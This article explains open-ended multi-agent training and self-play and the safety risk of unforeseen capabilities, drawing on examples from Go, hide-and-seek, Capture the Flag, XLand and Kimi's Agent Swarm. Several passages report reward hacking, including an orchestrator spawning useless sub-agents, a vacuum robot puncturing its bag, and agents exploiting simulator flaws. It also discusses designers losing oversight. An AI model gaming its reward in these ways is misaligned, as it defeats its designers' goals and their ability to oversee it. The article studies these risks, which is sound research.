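# Safety of open-ended multi-agent training and the risk of unforeseen capabilities from self-play

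## What is open-ended multi-agent training, and who uses it?

Multi-agent training is machine learning in which several AI systems learn in the same environment, so that each one changes what the others have to learn. Open-ended training has no fixed final task and is meant to keep producing new behaviour. Researchers combine the two because a system's rivals and partners can keep giving it new problems that no person has to write. This raises a safety question, because when people don't write the problems, they don't have a list of the skills that solving them will produce. Some of those skills may be unforeseen capabilities, which the designers neither specified nor expected.

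### The basic terms, on a Go board

The game of Go can illustrate most of the vocabulary. Two players take turns placing stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines, and whoever surrounds more territory wins. A program that plays Go is an agent, meaning a system that observes its surroundings (the board) and chooses actions (where to put the next stone). Its policy is the rule that turns what it observes into actions. In modern systems, the policy is usually a neural network, a large mathematical function whose numerical settings change during training.

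A reward is a number that scores the outcome, such as 1 for a win and −1 for a loss. In reinforcement learning, the agent learns by trial and error, as the training procedure adjusts its policy to make actions that led to higher reward more likely. Go is a zero-sum game because one player's gain is exactly the other's loss. Many situations are not zero-sum, such as when teammates share a reward, or when drivers on a busy road have different destinations but all want to avoid colliding.

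Leibo, Hughes and colleagues (2019), in *Autocurricula and the Emergence of Innovation from Social Interaction*, imagine a learner placing stones alone on a Go board. Its best plan is to lay them along the edge of the grid, and once it has found that plan it has nothing left to learn. Adding a second player, whose white stones get in the way of the black ones, produces a game that has occupied people for millennia.

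Somebody would have to keep changing the lone learner's task to push it further. A sequence of tasks chosen to direct learning is called a curriculum. For example, a Go teacher might start a pupil on a small board and move to larger ones. Designing such sequences for machines takes a lot of work, and Leibo and colleagues call the resulting shortage of good environments "the problem problem". A second learner offers a way around this shortage. When White finds an answer to Black's habits, Black has a new problem, and Black's solution gives White a new one. This is an autocurriculum, a sequence of challenges that arises because agents keep adapting to each other, without a person designing it.

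The easiest way to get a second learner is self-play, in which a system trains against copies or earlier versions of itself. The opponent is never far too strong or far too weak, and every game yields experience from both sides of the board. Self-play counts as multi-agent training even when only one network is learning, because its progress keeps changing the opponent. One known weakness is that a policy that improves against its latest opponent may forget how to beat an older one. As Leibo and colleagues note, successful versions therefore also play against a large and varied stock of past policies. In population training, several distinct policies learn side by side. A league is a population with organised matches, often including members that no longer train.

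### What makes training open-ended

Any of these arrangements can run out of novelty. To separate the ones that do from the ones that do not, Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, proposed a formal definition. A system produces a series of artifacts, which for a Go program could be the successive policies that training yields. An observer studies the artifacts up to some time t and builds a statistical model from them, then uses the model to predict a later artifact, T. The loss, written ℓ(t, T), measures how wrong the prediction is. The system is open-ended for that observer if it meets two conditions, where E stands for the average over chance:

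- Novelty: for every t and every T > t, there is a still later T′ > T such that E[ℓ(t, T′)] > E[ℓ(t, T)].
- Learnability: for every T and all t < t′ < T, E[ℓ(t′, T)] < E[ℓ(t, T)].

A system is novel if an observer who stops studying it at any point will always find something later that is harder to predict, and learnable if continuing to study it always improves the observer's predictions. A television showing uniform random noise is learnable but not novel, because the observer soon learns everything there is to know about the noise. If someone keeps switching the television to arbitrary new channels, it becomes novel but is no longer learnable, because past channels don't help the observer predict the next one.

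Whether a system counts as open-ended depends on the observer and the time span. Hughes and colleagues give the example of a system that designs aircraft. A mouse could not learn from the designs and an alien with vast knowledge of aerospace would find nothing new in them, but for an engineering student the system is open-ended. They class AdA, an agent that practises on a space of 25 billion task variants in a simulated 3D world, as finitely open-ended because it kept showing new abilities for about a month of training and then began to level off.

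The novelty condition matters most for safety. It in effect requires that any forecast made on a fixed date get worse as training proceeds, so in a system that met the definition, unforeseen behaviour would be an expected result and not a malfunction. Hughes and colleagues accept this, describing open-ended systems as "increasingly unpredictable by design". The learnability condition offers some reassurance, but only while people can understand the artifacts the system produces. Once they can't, the system is no longer open-ended for human observers, and they can no longer give it informed oversight.

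Self-play in a closed game such as chess or Go only partly meets the definition. Hughes and colleagues count AlphaGo, the Go program that DeepMind built in the 2010s, as open-ended for human observers because it made winning moves that professionals would rarely have played, people improved by studying them, and further training still produced policies that beat those people. But the rules that make the search manageable also restrict it to Go, so it will not lead to a discovery in chemistry. A program that reached perfect play would also have nothing further to find, and some games are much closer to that limit than others. Leibo and colleagues expect games with few strategies to settle into an equilibrium, whereas Go and chess, which are finite but enormous, seem to keep yielding innovations under self-play.

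### From backgammon to models that set their own problems

Self-play is almost as old as machine learning; Hughes and colleagues trace it to Arthur Samuel's work of 1959. Its first success against strong human players was TD-Gammon, a backgammon program that Gerald Tesauro described in 1995 and that could compete with experts. AlphaGo followed in 2016. Its successor AlphaZero played Go, chess and the Japanese game shogi. It used search to improve on its current policy, then learned from the resulting games. Some of its sacrifices surprised chess professionals. By 2022, systems that combined reinforcement learning with self-play had reached or passed human level in the video games StarCraft II and Dota 2 and the board games Stratego and Diplomacy.

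Developers trained language models mainly on large, fixed collections of human writing. Hughes and colleagues argue that such a model cannot be open-ended for an observer able to model the same collection. Self-play is one way around this limit. In self-play for language models, a proposer invents problems, a solver attempts them, and an evaluation method supplies the reward. *Toward LLM Self-Play Under Data Scarcity* (Yu, Mou and colleagues, 2026) sorts the existing methods into three families. In the first, a single model both generates the tasks and evaluates its own answers. In the second, agents with unequal roles improve by helping or opposing one another. In the third, models play competitive games or work in teams with several roles.

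Yu and colleagues also found that this work is concentrated in domains such as programming and mathematics, where a compiler or a symbolic checker can determine whether an answer is right. This fits the earlier history, since the rules of Go and chess determine who won, and tests that a program passes or fails are the nearest equivalent in language. There is no comparable test for a short story or a scientific hypothesis.

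So far, these loops have been less open-ended than intended. In a related case, Yu and colleagues repeatedly trained two versions of the Qwen2.5-Math model on answers the models had labelled themselves. By the third round, average scores on mathematics benchmarks had risen from 37.1 to 40.3 for the smaller model and from 45.3 to 50.6 for the larger. Further rounds raised scores little or lowered them, which the researchers attributed to accumulating errors in the labels. They also had several models write 1,000 queries each and estimated how many distinct kinds each set contained. Without examples in the prompt, the most varied set scored 12.0. When the prompts drew on a full pool of 175 existing instructions, the figure rose to 29.1. This experiment tested prompting, not training, but it suggests that a proposer without outside examples produces a fairly narrow range of tasks.

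### Who trains this way in 2026

The best-known case for this direction is "Welcome to the Era of Experience" (2025), by David Silver, who led the AlphaGo project, and Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning. Amii's *The Era of Experience & The Age of Design* (2025) summarises their proposal as a shift from learning solely from human data towards systems that learn from their own interactions and observations. Yu and colleagues, who also worry that good human data is running short, treat self-play as a core way to make this shift. But Silver and Sutton's argument is for experience in general, and would apply equally to an agent that learned alone from the results of laboratory experiments. The specific case for many agents is closer to Hughes and colleagues' argument that several learners in one environment keep changing each other's best strategy, perhaps without end.

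Among developers of large language models, the Chinese company Moonshot AI has published the fullest account of such training. *Kimi K2.5* (Kimi Team, 2026) describes a feature named Agent Swarm, in which one agent, the orchestrator, breaks a task into pieces and creates sub-agents that work on them in parallel. On broad search tasks, Agent Swarm cut waiting time by a factor of up to 4.5 compared with a single agent and raised a standard accuracy measure from 72.8% to 79.0%.

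The team used reinforcement learning to teach the orchestrator when and how to divide the work. Most of its reward came from the quality of the final result, but it also received two temporary bonuses, which the team reduced to zero over the course of training. The first rewarded creating sub-agents, since an orchestrator otherwise tends to do everything itself. On its own, that bonus encourages reward hacking, which means earning reward without serving the reward's purpose. The orchestrator can create many sub-agents without dividing the task in any useful way. To prevent this, the second bonus rewarded completed subtasks.

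But only the orchestrator learned. The Kimi Team chose to run the sub-agents on fixed checkpoints, which are saved copies of a model from one moment in training, for two reasons. Credit is hard to assign, because some sub-agents may do badly when the final answer is right, or well when it is wrong. Training everything at once also tends to be unstable. Kimi's *Agent Swarm Capabilities* compares the arrangement to a football team in which the coach is trained but the players are not. Kimi's *Agent Swarm*, the product page for the later K3 Swarm model, names the same training method, now with up to 300 sub-agents.

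The orchestrator adapts to its sub-agents, but they don't adapt to it, so the mutual pressure that drives an autocurriculum is missing. This limits what we can conclude from the example. Yet in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces*, a survey of work up to May 2026, Zhang (2026) calls Kimi the clearest public example of trained coordination among language-model agents. Research groups publish more freely. Of the 84 works in Zhang's collection, 42 are reinforcement-learning methods, mostly for training such teams or some part of them. These methods include self-play and safety training that pits an attacker against a defender.

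The leading American laboratories disclose much less. OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code both run several software-writing agents in parallel, but Zhang found that the companies' public material does not show whether they train for coordination. The same is true of GPT-5.6, which OpenAI released in mid-2026 with a mode that spawns sub-agents. According to DeepLearning.AI's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Family, New Ways to Train Robots, Models Invoking Models*, OpenAI said that it used reinforcement learning to reward successful reasoning, but revealed little else about its methods. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether, or how much, the companies with the most capable models use joint training.

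The use of many agents together does not establish that they were trained together, because agents can be trained separately and then work as a team. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presents a proof, produced by an internal OpenAI system in September 2026, that the equations of fluid motion can break down in finite time. According to the headline of TechSpot's *OpenAI claims 10,000 of its AI agents solved one of mathematics' hardest* (2026), the effort involved 10,000 agents and took 88 hours. Zhang also cites sixteen parallel copies of Anthropic's Claude that jointly built a C compiler. Neither example shows how the agents acquired the ability to do this work together.

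Training agents together differs from having finished agents work together because, in training, one agent's behaviour changes another's policy, and the change remains after the session ends. Finished agents may respond to what the others write, but their policies stay the same. Those fixed policies can still combine in ways that surprise the team's operators. Such surprises are a hazard in their own right, but they are weak evidence on whether agents develop new skills by adapting to each other. The distinction is less clear if a developer records a team's work and later trains a model on the recordings, because the teamwork then becomes part of the training.

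## Why do agents that train together learn things nobody specified?

Agents that train together learn skills nobody specified because each agent's progress changes what earns reward for the others. Leibo and colleagues built their theory on this point. In their Go example, the best plan for an agent learning alone never changes. When there is an opponent, the value of every arrangement of stones depends on how the opponent plays, which changes as the opponent learns.

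### How a rival's progress becomes a new problem

Leibo and colleagues define a challenge as a change in how valuable one policy is compared with others. Suppose Black has an opening that wins 70% of its games, until White learns a reply that cuts this to 40%. The rules and the reward have not changed, but an opening that Black had dropped because it won only half the time is now the better choice. Ordinary reinforcement learning will move Black towards it, and Black's success will then be a challenge for White. Leibo and colleagues call such challenges exogenous, meaning they originate outside the agent that faces them.

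A rival's change of strategy can lead an agent to learn a skill it had no reason to learn before. The agent usually can't just switch to a different strategy, because it doesn't already know how to carry out every one. For example, defending a base in a video game takes hundreds of small movements, and an agent with a new reason to defend must learn them.

The theory also addresses an old difficulty in reinforcement learning. An agent can exploit what it knows by repeating its best action so far, or explore by trying something that looks worse. Random exploration is very unlikely to produce a complex skill, and an agent that only exploits gets stuck on the first decent solution it finds. But when other agents are also learning, that solution may stop working. An agent that only follows its reward then ends up in situations it has never met. Leibo and colleagues call this "exploration by exploitation".

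Leibo, Perolat and colleagues (2018) tested the idea in *Malthusian Reinforcement Learning* with a game named Clamity. Each agent is a young clam that can swim for up to 250 steps and settle at any time. Once settled, it can't move, but it grows a shell and earns reward by filtering food from the water. Rich patches of nutrients lie more than ten steps from the start. A clam that settles at step 20 feeds for 230 steps and one that settles at step 19 feeds for 231, so settling a little earlier earns more reward. A lone learner therefore settles earlier and earlier until it does so on its first move, and it never finds the patches.

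In the game Clamity, clams whose shells touch get no food, a rule that affects only agents that share the game with others. The training algorithm runs several copies of the game and sends more members of a population to the copies where that population has done well, so success leads to crowding. Crowding reduces the reward for settling immediately, which makes it worthwhile to swim further. Agents trained this way learned to do so, while agents trained alone kept settling too early. But Clamity was designed to be hard for agents exploring alone, so the result shows that the mechanism can work, not how often it matters elsewhere.

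### Problems that arise inside a group

Agents in the same group can also create problems for one another, which Leibo and colleagues call endogenous challenges. For example, ten agents might fish in one lake. An extra fish is worth 1 to the agent that catches it but reduces the value of the group's future catches by 2, or 0.2 per agent. Each agent therefore gains 0.8 by taking an extra fish, but if all ten do so, each gains 1 and loses 2.

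No agent can fix this alone, because its own restraint barely affects the stock. The group needs something like a rule with penalties. In one experiment that Leibo and colleagues cite, some agents learned to punish others for taking too much, and the group began to cooperate. Punishing others also hurts the punisher, though, so each agent would prefer to leave it to somebody else, which gives the group a new dilemma. Leibo and colleagues suspect that this never ends, because solving one social dilemma creates another. They draw mainly on studies of human societies, and they call the evidence from artificial agents "hints".

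### When learning goes in circles

Constant adaptation does not guarantee progress. In rock-paper-scissors, an agent can adapt forever and learn nothing. Suppose a win scores 1, a loss −1 and a draw 0, and the agent trains only against its own latest version. The first version always plays rock.

| Round | Opponent plays | Best reply | Score against this opponent | Average score against all three moves |
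|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Rock | Paper | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | Paper | Scissors | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | Scissors | Rock | 1 | 0 |

In round 4 the opponent plays rock again. Each policy still beats one move, loses to one and draws with one, as the first did, even though every round ends with a perfect score and a chart of the training reward would look like success. In a richer game, an agent might carry out each strategy slightly differently each time, but the underlying challenges would still repeat.

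Training against the whole history breaks this loop. Suppose the agent has two past versions, one that plays rock and one that plays paper, and meets each half the time. Scissors now averages 0, because it beats paper and loses to rock. Rock averages −0.5 and paper 0.5, so the best reply is to stay with paper. As the history grows, the mix of past opponents drifts towards equal shares of all three moves, against which every reply averages 0. The cycling and the learning both fade, because the agent has no better strategy left to find in this game.

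In larger games, cycles can also arise when agents forget how to beat earlier opponents, whose tricks then work again. Bansal, Pachocki and colleagues (2017), in *Emergent Complexity via Multi-Agent Competition*, measured how much training against old opponents helps in simulated sumo wrestling. They trained humanoid figures against four different ranges of past opponents, then matched the trained agents against each other. Agents that had met only the latest version of their opponent won 25% of their matches on average, while those that had met versions from the more recent half of training won 63%.

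Drawing opponents from the full training history gave only 35%. The researchers suggest this is because an untrained humanoid falls over within a few steps, so it offers no practice. The full history worked best with a four-legged body, which is a reasonable opponent even when it moves at random.

*Digital Red Queen* (Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues, 2026) found a similar benefit among computer programs that compete in Core War, a game in which each program tries to crash the others inside a simulated computer. In each round, a language model repeatedly revises programs, and a selection procedure keeps the ones that do best against earlier winners. When programs faced the last ten winners instead of only the last one, the number of rock-paper-scissors triangles among the programs fell by 77%. The language model itself did not learn during this process, so the result concerns adapting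 opponents in general, not the training of language models.

Some forgetting is harmless. AlphaGo Zero, a successor to AlphaGo, rediscovered several standard sequences that human experts play, then dropped some of them in favour of new variations. Leibo and colleagues presume that the old ones had proved inferior. Whether or not the forgetting is harmless, a finished policy doesn't show every skill that the agent learned in training.

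### Skill and cycles in the same game

Most games combine steady progress with some cycling. Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues (2019), in *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games*, showed how to separate the two. Write φ(v, w) for agent v's result against agent w, positive for a win and negative for a loss, so that φ(v, w) = −φ(w, v). They proved that any such game is a sum of two parts:

φ(v, w) = [f(v) − f(w)] + c(v, w)

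The part in square brackets is transitive. Each agent has a rating f, and if A beats B and B beats C, then A beats C. The other part, c, is cyclic, which means each agent's results average to zero over all possible opponents, as in rock-paper-scissors.

For example, suppose that each player has a skill rating and a style (rock, paper or scissors), and that having the style that beats the opponent's is worth 1 point. A rock player rated 3 beats a paper player rated 1, because 3 − 1 − 1 = 1, but loses to a paper player rated 2.5, because 3 − 2.5 − 1 = −0.5. Style can change the result only when the ratings are within 1 point of each other, and otherwise the higher-rated player wins.

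Self-play assumes that skill is transitive, so an agent that can beat its latest version can also beat all the earlier ones. This may be false when style of play matters. The agent's opponent also has to improve along with it. Under the Elo rating system used in chess, an agent that already beats a weak opponent almost every time can hardly raise its score by playing better, so it has almost no signal to learn from.

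Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues (2020) proposed in *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* that the games people enjoy are shaped like a spinning top, where height stands for skill and width for the amount of cycling at that skill level. Few strategies are nearly unbeatable and few lose to everything, so the top is narrow at both ends and wide in the middle.

The middle can be enormous. Czarnecki and colleagues proved that Go contains a cycle of at least 2¹⁰⁰⁰ strategies. In their construction, two players use their early moves as a code to identify themselves, and then one loses on purpose if the cycle requires it. Sensible players wouldn't do this, so the proof has little bearing on ordinary matches. Their evidence for the spinning-top shape comes from simulations of nine games, most with around 1,000 agents. All nine showed the shape, while some games that theorists had invented for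 study did not. *JiangJun* (2023) reports the same shape for Xiangqi, or Chinese chess.

The shape helps explain why the number of opponents matters. An agent can beat a single opponent by switching style. If its opponents cover every style at a given skill level, only a more skilled agent can beat them all. In the simulations, small populations kept cycling through the same strategies, but once a population passed a critical size, almost every run reached the best strategies.

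The narrow tip also limits the theory. *A social path to human-like artificial intelligence* (Duéñez-Guzmán, Sadedin and colleagues, 2024), which Leibo co-wrote, argues that an arms race between two opponents eventually stops giving the agents new experience, because few distinct strategies remain near the tip. The researchers expect lasting innovation only where there are more players or where interests are not directly opposed, and they wrote that existing multi-agent algorithms still failed to make innovations build on one another. The theory therefore explains how unforeseen skills can arise but does not predict that they will keep arising indefinitely. This is limited comfort for safety, because a system can overtake the best people before it runs out of things to learn, as AlphaGo did.

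### Why designers steer only indirectly

*Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI* (Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman, 2020) argues that open-ended training weakens designers' ability to control what agents learn through the choice of reward. The paper distinguishes three levels. The ideal objective is what the designer wants, which normally includes not causing harm. The explicit incentives are the pressures the algorithm actually applies. The agent incentives are whatever the resulting agents in effect pursue.

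They illustrate the levels with biological evolution, imagining that someone wanted it to produce beneficial intelligence. The explicit incentive was to survive and reproduce, which has no obvious connection to that goal. Humans then developed their own incentives, such as hunger, which helped their ancestors reproduce but now contributes to obesity.

*Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning* (Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2018) describes how DeepMind trained 30 agents together to play Capture the Flag. Two teams try to seize each other's flag, and the team with more captures after five minutes wins. The ideal objective was an agent that could play well on unfamiliar maps and with unfamiliar teammates. The explicit incentive was to win matches, since the algorithm replaced weak agents with altered copies of stronger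 ones.

A single win or loss after thousands of actions gives an agent very little to learn from, so each agent also had an internal reward, which put its own weights on the events that earn game points, such as capturing a flag. The algorithm changed these weights from copy to copy and kept the versions that led to wins. The weights are the closest thing in this run to agent incentives, although a policy trained on them could still learn to pursue a slightly different goal.

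The researchers did not choose the agents' final weights or tactics. The agents learned to defend their own base and to wait in the opposing base for the flag to reappear. Partway through training, they also began following a teammate who was carrying the flag, but they later stopped. They eventually won more often than strong human players.

Specifying less also made the agents better. In the same study, agents with hand-tuned rewards for game events levelled off below strong human players, while agents rewarded only for winning learned nothing. Bansal and colleagues saw something similar in sumo. They gave all their agents a hand-written reward for basics such as standing up, but phased it out early in training for some of them. The agents that kept the reward learned only to stand and move towards the centre of the ring, and they lost clearly to the others. Developers who want strong agents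 therefore have a practical reason to leave details unspecified.

But selecting agents for winning controls only the behavior that affects whether they win. A Capture the Flag agent whose internal reward overvalued chasing opponents would lose matches, and the algorithm would replace it. A habit with no effect on the results could persist even if the designers didn't want it.

Ecoffet and colleagues compare the designer of such a system to the regulator of an economy, who sets the rules but does not design the products. How well the comparison fits depends on what the training is for. The designers of a Go program want a strong player and reward it for winning, so the goal and the reward almost coincide and only the means are left unspecified. The same is largely true of Capture the Flag. The gap between goal and reward is much wider when developers use competition to produce something else,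 such as general intelligence, because they are betting that it will appear as a by-product.

Indirect control can still be effective. People bred friendly dogs from wolves, and a breeding experiment produced tame foxes in only 30 generations. But an attempt to increase honey production led to "killer bees", and cane toads released in Australia did great ecological damage without affecting the problem they were meant to solve. Ecoffet and colleagues cite all four cases and draw no firm conclusion. One difference is that the fox breeders selected directly for a trait they could see, whereas the people who released the toads intervened in a whole ecosystem. Open-ended training with many agents could resemble either, depending on whether its designers can recognise the traits that matter.

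### What other learners add

Agents that train alone also surprise their designers. Ecoffet and colleagues give the example of a robot vacuum cleaner that is rewarded for collecting dirt and might learn to puncture its bag and collect the same dirt repeatedly. This is reward hacking, and it can happen without other agents. Unexpected behaviour alone is therefore not evidence for Leibo and colleagues' theory.

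When agents train together, the training itself creates part of the problem each one has to solve. White's new reply in Go becomes a problem for Black only once White has learned it. The vacuum cleaner's loophole, by contrast, exists before training begins, and a designer who thought hard enough about the bag and the reward could find it. The rules of Go also determine every possible game before training, but nobody could work through them all in advance.

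The best way to isolate this effect is to compare a fixed opponent with a changing one. Kumar and colleagues took 294 human-written Core War programs and evolved a separate challenger against each. Together, the challengers beat or tied with 96.3% of the human programs, but a single challenger beat or tied with only 27.9% on average. In a second experiment, each round's winner joined the opponents for the next round. The new programs became steadily better, on average, against human programs not used in their training, and one beat 80% of those programs. These runs also lasted for many rounds, so the changing opponents may not account for the whole gain.

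Skills learned against a rival can also be useful without one. Bansal and colleagues took an agent trained in sumo and exposed it to simulated wind, which had not been part of its training. In the weakest wind it stayed up for an average of 372 steps out of a possible 500, while an agent that had learned to walk alone lasted 179. In the strongest wind the figures were 123 and 95. The comparison is a little unfair, because only the sumo agent had been pushed during training. A lone agent trained against random shoves might have done just as well.

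This suggests that competition is not the only way to produce surprising skills. A lone agent can also work through a changing series of problems if a person or a program supplies them. Training with other learners creates such a series without anyone having to write it, and tends to keep the problems at about the right difficulty.

How far the series can go still depends on the environment. *Neural MMO* (2019), which presents a large simulated world for many agents, calls competition "a curriculum magnifier" and compares environments to climates, with jungles supporting more kinds of life than deserts. Rock-paper-scissors is close to a desert, since it has three moves and none takes any skill. A world in which agents can write and run programs is far richer, so a designer who knew its rules could predict much less about what the agents might learn there.

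## What unforeseen behaviour has appeared in games and simulated worlds?

The best-documented surprises from multi-agent training come from games and simulated worlds, where researchers can replay every match. Some are new strategies within rules that the designers fully understood, such as an unfamiliar opening in Go. In others, agents exploit flaws in the environment that the designers did not intend or notice. A few look like new general skills that also work on tasks the agents never practised. The distinction matters because general skills, unlike a Go opening, can be useful outside the environment where the agents learned them.

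### Hide-and-seek

The longest chain of surprises comes from an OpenAI experiment. In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019) trained two small teams to play hide-and-seek in a world with simulated physics. The hiders try to stay out of the seekers' line of sight. The play area contains boxes, ramps and fixed walls, and the layout changes from game to game. The seekers can't move at first, which gives the hiders time to run away or rearrange objects.

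The agents can only move, grab objects, and lock objects in place so that the other team can't shift them. At each step, the hiders receive +1 if all of them are hidden and −1 if a seeker can see any of them, and the seekers receive the opposite. The agents receive no direct reward for using boxes or ramps, but they still went through six phases of strategy.

| Phase | Who adapted | What they learned | Games played by then |
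|---|---|---|---|
| Chasing | Both teams | Seekers chase and hiders run away | Early in training |
| Forts | Hiders | Push boxes together or against walls, lock them, and hide inside | About 25 million |
| Ramp use | Seekers | Carry a ramp to the fort and climb over its wall | About 100 million |
| Ramp defence | Hiders | Move the ramps to the edge of the play area and lock them before building | About 110 million |
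| Box surfing | Seekers | Ride on top of a box to the fort | About 380 million |
| Surf defence | Hiders | Lock every spare box before building | Later still |

To surf, a seeker brings a box to one of the locked ramps, climbs the ramp and steps onto the box. It then grabs the box beneath it and moves. This works because the simulator lets an agent push itself along even when it is off the ground, and anything it holds moves with it.

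Baker and colleagues had expected ramp defence to be the last phase, because it seemed to take away the seekers' only useful tool. Box surfing appeared about 270 million games later, a wait more than twice as long as all the earlier phases combined. If the team had stopped at 200 million games, they would have had good reason to think the agents had finished finding strategies. OpenAI wrote on its website that the agents used some strategies "we did not know our environment supported".

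Building forts and using ramps were new strategies within known rules. The designers had supplied movable objects and knew that agents could climb ramps, though they never rewarded fort building or ramp use. Box surfing is better described as exploiting a flaw, because it depends on a detail of the movement controls whose consequences the designers had missed.

Packt Hub, a technology news site, listed several other flaws the team found. Some hiders used the way objects collide in the simulator to push ramps out of the play area. Seekers learned to run at a wall with a ramp at the right angle and launch themselves into the air. In rare cases a hider took a box and ran away with it forever, which it could do as long as leaving the play area carried no penalty. OpenAI's final design penalises agents for going too far outside.

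How much the agents discovered depended on the training conditions. Baker and colleagues found that less varied worlds produced fewer phases, and that hiders sometimes settled for running away with a box as a portable shield. The amount of experience used in each network update also mattered. With the two smallest amounts that OpenAI tried, the agents never reached ramp defence within their allotted games. A small pilot run could therefore have missed most of the behaviour that the full run produced.

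The opponents also seem to have mattered. OpenAI trained other agents in the same world with a reward for reaching situations they had rarely met before. These agents moved objects around with no obvious purpose and did not build forts. This suggests that curiosity alone would not have produced the forts, at least in the training these agents received. However, the comparison is based largely on watching the agents, and it covers only one other way of encouraging exploration.

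Baker and colleagues thought this environment would probably yield no more than six phases, because they considered the available strategies "inherently bounded". Their earlier mistake about ramp defence is a reason for some caution about this forecast, but the reasoning is sound, since the seekers have little left to work with once the hiders have locked every ramp and box.

### New knowledge in Go and chess

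Board games are a cleaner test of invention because their rules have no hidden physics. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2017) describes AlphaGo Zero, which started from random moves and saw no human games. The program chose each move by using its network to guide a search of 1,600 simulated continuations. Training then adjusted the network to predict the search's preferred moves and the eventual winner, which made the next search stronger. After 36 hours, the program had overtaken the version of AlphaGo that beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. After 72 hours and 4.9 million games, it beat that version 100 games to 0.

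AlphaGo Zero came to prefer some corner sequences that were previously unknown. It also learned in an unusual order. Human beginners learn almost at once about ladders, which are capturing sequences that can run across the whole board. AlphaGo Zero learned them only late in training, when its play was already sophisticated in other respects. A teacher who judged its progress by the usual order of lessons would have misjudged its abilities.

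The researchers also trained a similar network to imitate experts. It predicted professional players' moves more accurately than AlphaGo Zero did, but AlphaGo Zero was beating it within a day of training, so similarity to human play was a poor guide to strength.

AlphaZero used almost the same method for three games. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) reports that it overtook the champion chess program Stockfish after four hours of training and the champion shogi program Elmo in less than two. In 100-game matches, it lost no games to Stockfish and eight to Elmo. It also independently found the twelve most popular human chess openings. So much of what self-play produced was knowledge that people already had and could have predicted.

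Some of what AlphaZero learned about chess through self-play was new. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) searched its network for chess concepts and kept those that contained information present in its games but not in human games. In one position, most players would continue an attack on one side of the board, but AlphaZero retreats its queen to regroup on the other side. The researchers showed positions like this to four top grandmasters, who became better at finding AlphaZero's moves after studying its solutions.

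This is encouraging for oversight because experts can sometimes learn what a system has discovered. But Schut and colleagues first discarded any concept that they could not teach to another AI system. Their result therefore shows that people can learn some of AlphaZero's new knowledge, but not how much of the rest people could grasp.

AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero produced new strategies within known rules. AlphaZero mastered three games with one general learning method, but the researchers trained a separate, specialised network for each game. The textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) points out that a network trained on shogi cannot play Go well.

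### Wrestlers and flag carriers

Bansal and colleagues trained simulated wrestlers that had bodies to control, which left more room for odd solutions. The winner of a sumo bout received 1,000 points and the loser −1,000. Both agents received −1,000 for a draw, so neither could do well just by avoiding defeat. The humanoids developed a stable fighting stance and learned to knock opponents over with their heads. In a separate run, one agent learned to charge, and its opponent learned to step aside at the edge of the ring.

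The same team built three other contests. In one, a runner had to get past a blocker, which learned to raise an arm. The runner eventually learned to duck under it. In a penalty shoot-out, the kicker learned to move quickly from side to side near the ball to mislead the defender. The early practice rewards contained no term for ducking or feinting.

Most of these were new strategies within known rules, and anyone who has watched wrestling or football could have suggested them. It was harder to predict which ones would appear. Bansal and colleagues found that runs differing only in their random starting point often produced different behaviour. The wrestlers' steadiness in simulated wind may reflect a general skill, though a modest one, since balance helps both in wrestling and in wind.

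Jaderberg and colleagues trained agents to play Capture the Flag in teams, with a new map for every match so that the agents could not succeed by memorising routes. After about 450,000 games, pairs of agents captured on average 16 more flags per game than pairs of experienced human players, on maps that neither had seen before. Two professional game testers then practised against one fixed pair of agents. After twelve hours, the testers still won only a quarter of their games.

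Part of this advantage came from faster reactions and more accurate tagging. The agents responded to a newly visible opponent in 258 milliseconds, compared with 559 for the humans, and 80% of their attempts to tag opponents succeeded, compared with 48% for the humans. When the researchers reduced the agents' accuracy to the human level, the agents won less often but still more often than the humans, so their tactics must also have contributed.

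The agents had reinvented, within known rules, good strategies that were already familiar from human play. But nobody had specified how their networks would represent the game. By about 200,000 games, one network had a single unit that was active only when a teammate held the flag.

### Skills that work on new tasks

The strongest evidence of general skill comes from XLand, a simulated 3D world that DeepMind built to contain a huge range of games. In *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues, 2021), each game combined simple conditions, such as holding a purple sphere or being near a yellow one. Players could have opposing goals, such as one earning reward for seeing the other, who earned reward for staying unseen. Some players carried a gadget that froze objects in place for five seconds, while others could temporarily remove objects or opponents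 from the world.

The final agent had trained on about 700,000 different games. On test tasks held back from training, it earned some reward 95% of the time, and Stooke and colleagues traced the remaining failures to tasks that were impossible even for a person. But this is a weak test, because the agent only has to meet its goal for one of the 900 steps in a game, which it might do by luck.

In one episode, Stooke and colleagues placed the agent in a world where its target stood on an upper floor with no ramp up to it, a situation that could never have arisen in training. The agent threw objects around until a slab happened to land against the upper floor, then froze the slab in place and walked up it.

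In another test, the agent had to put a purple cube near both a black and a yellow one while keeping those two apart. It moved the cubes around for most of a minute, found an arrangement that worked, and stopped. It could not see its reward, so it must have recognised the solution by looking at the cubes.

These episodes are hand-picked, and Stooke and colleagues offer two explanations for the behaviour. The agent may have thrown objects in search of a ramp, or it may only have learned to move things around when nothing else worked. Either way, the behaviour carried over to a new problem, so it is a better candidate for a general skill than anything in Go or sumo. But all the tasks shared the same physics, objects and controls, so the skill had only been shown to work within XLand.

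The two-player tests also produced behaviour that nobody had asked for. The researchers matched 13 checkpoints of the agent against each other, in 1,000 worlds per pairing. One test was a version of Chicken, a game in which each player can cooperate or try to dominate. As training went on, the agent cooperated more often with copies of itself but dominated its early, weaker versions. Stooke and colleagues suggest that cooperation requires two capable players. Testing the agent only against copies of itself would have made it seem more cooperative than it was.

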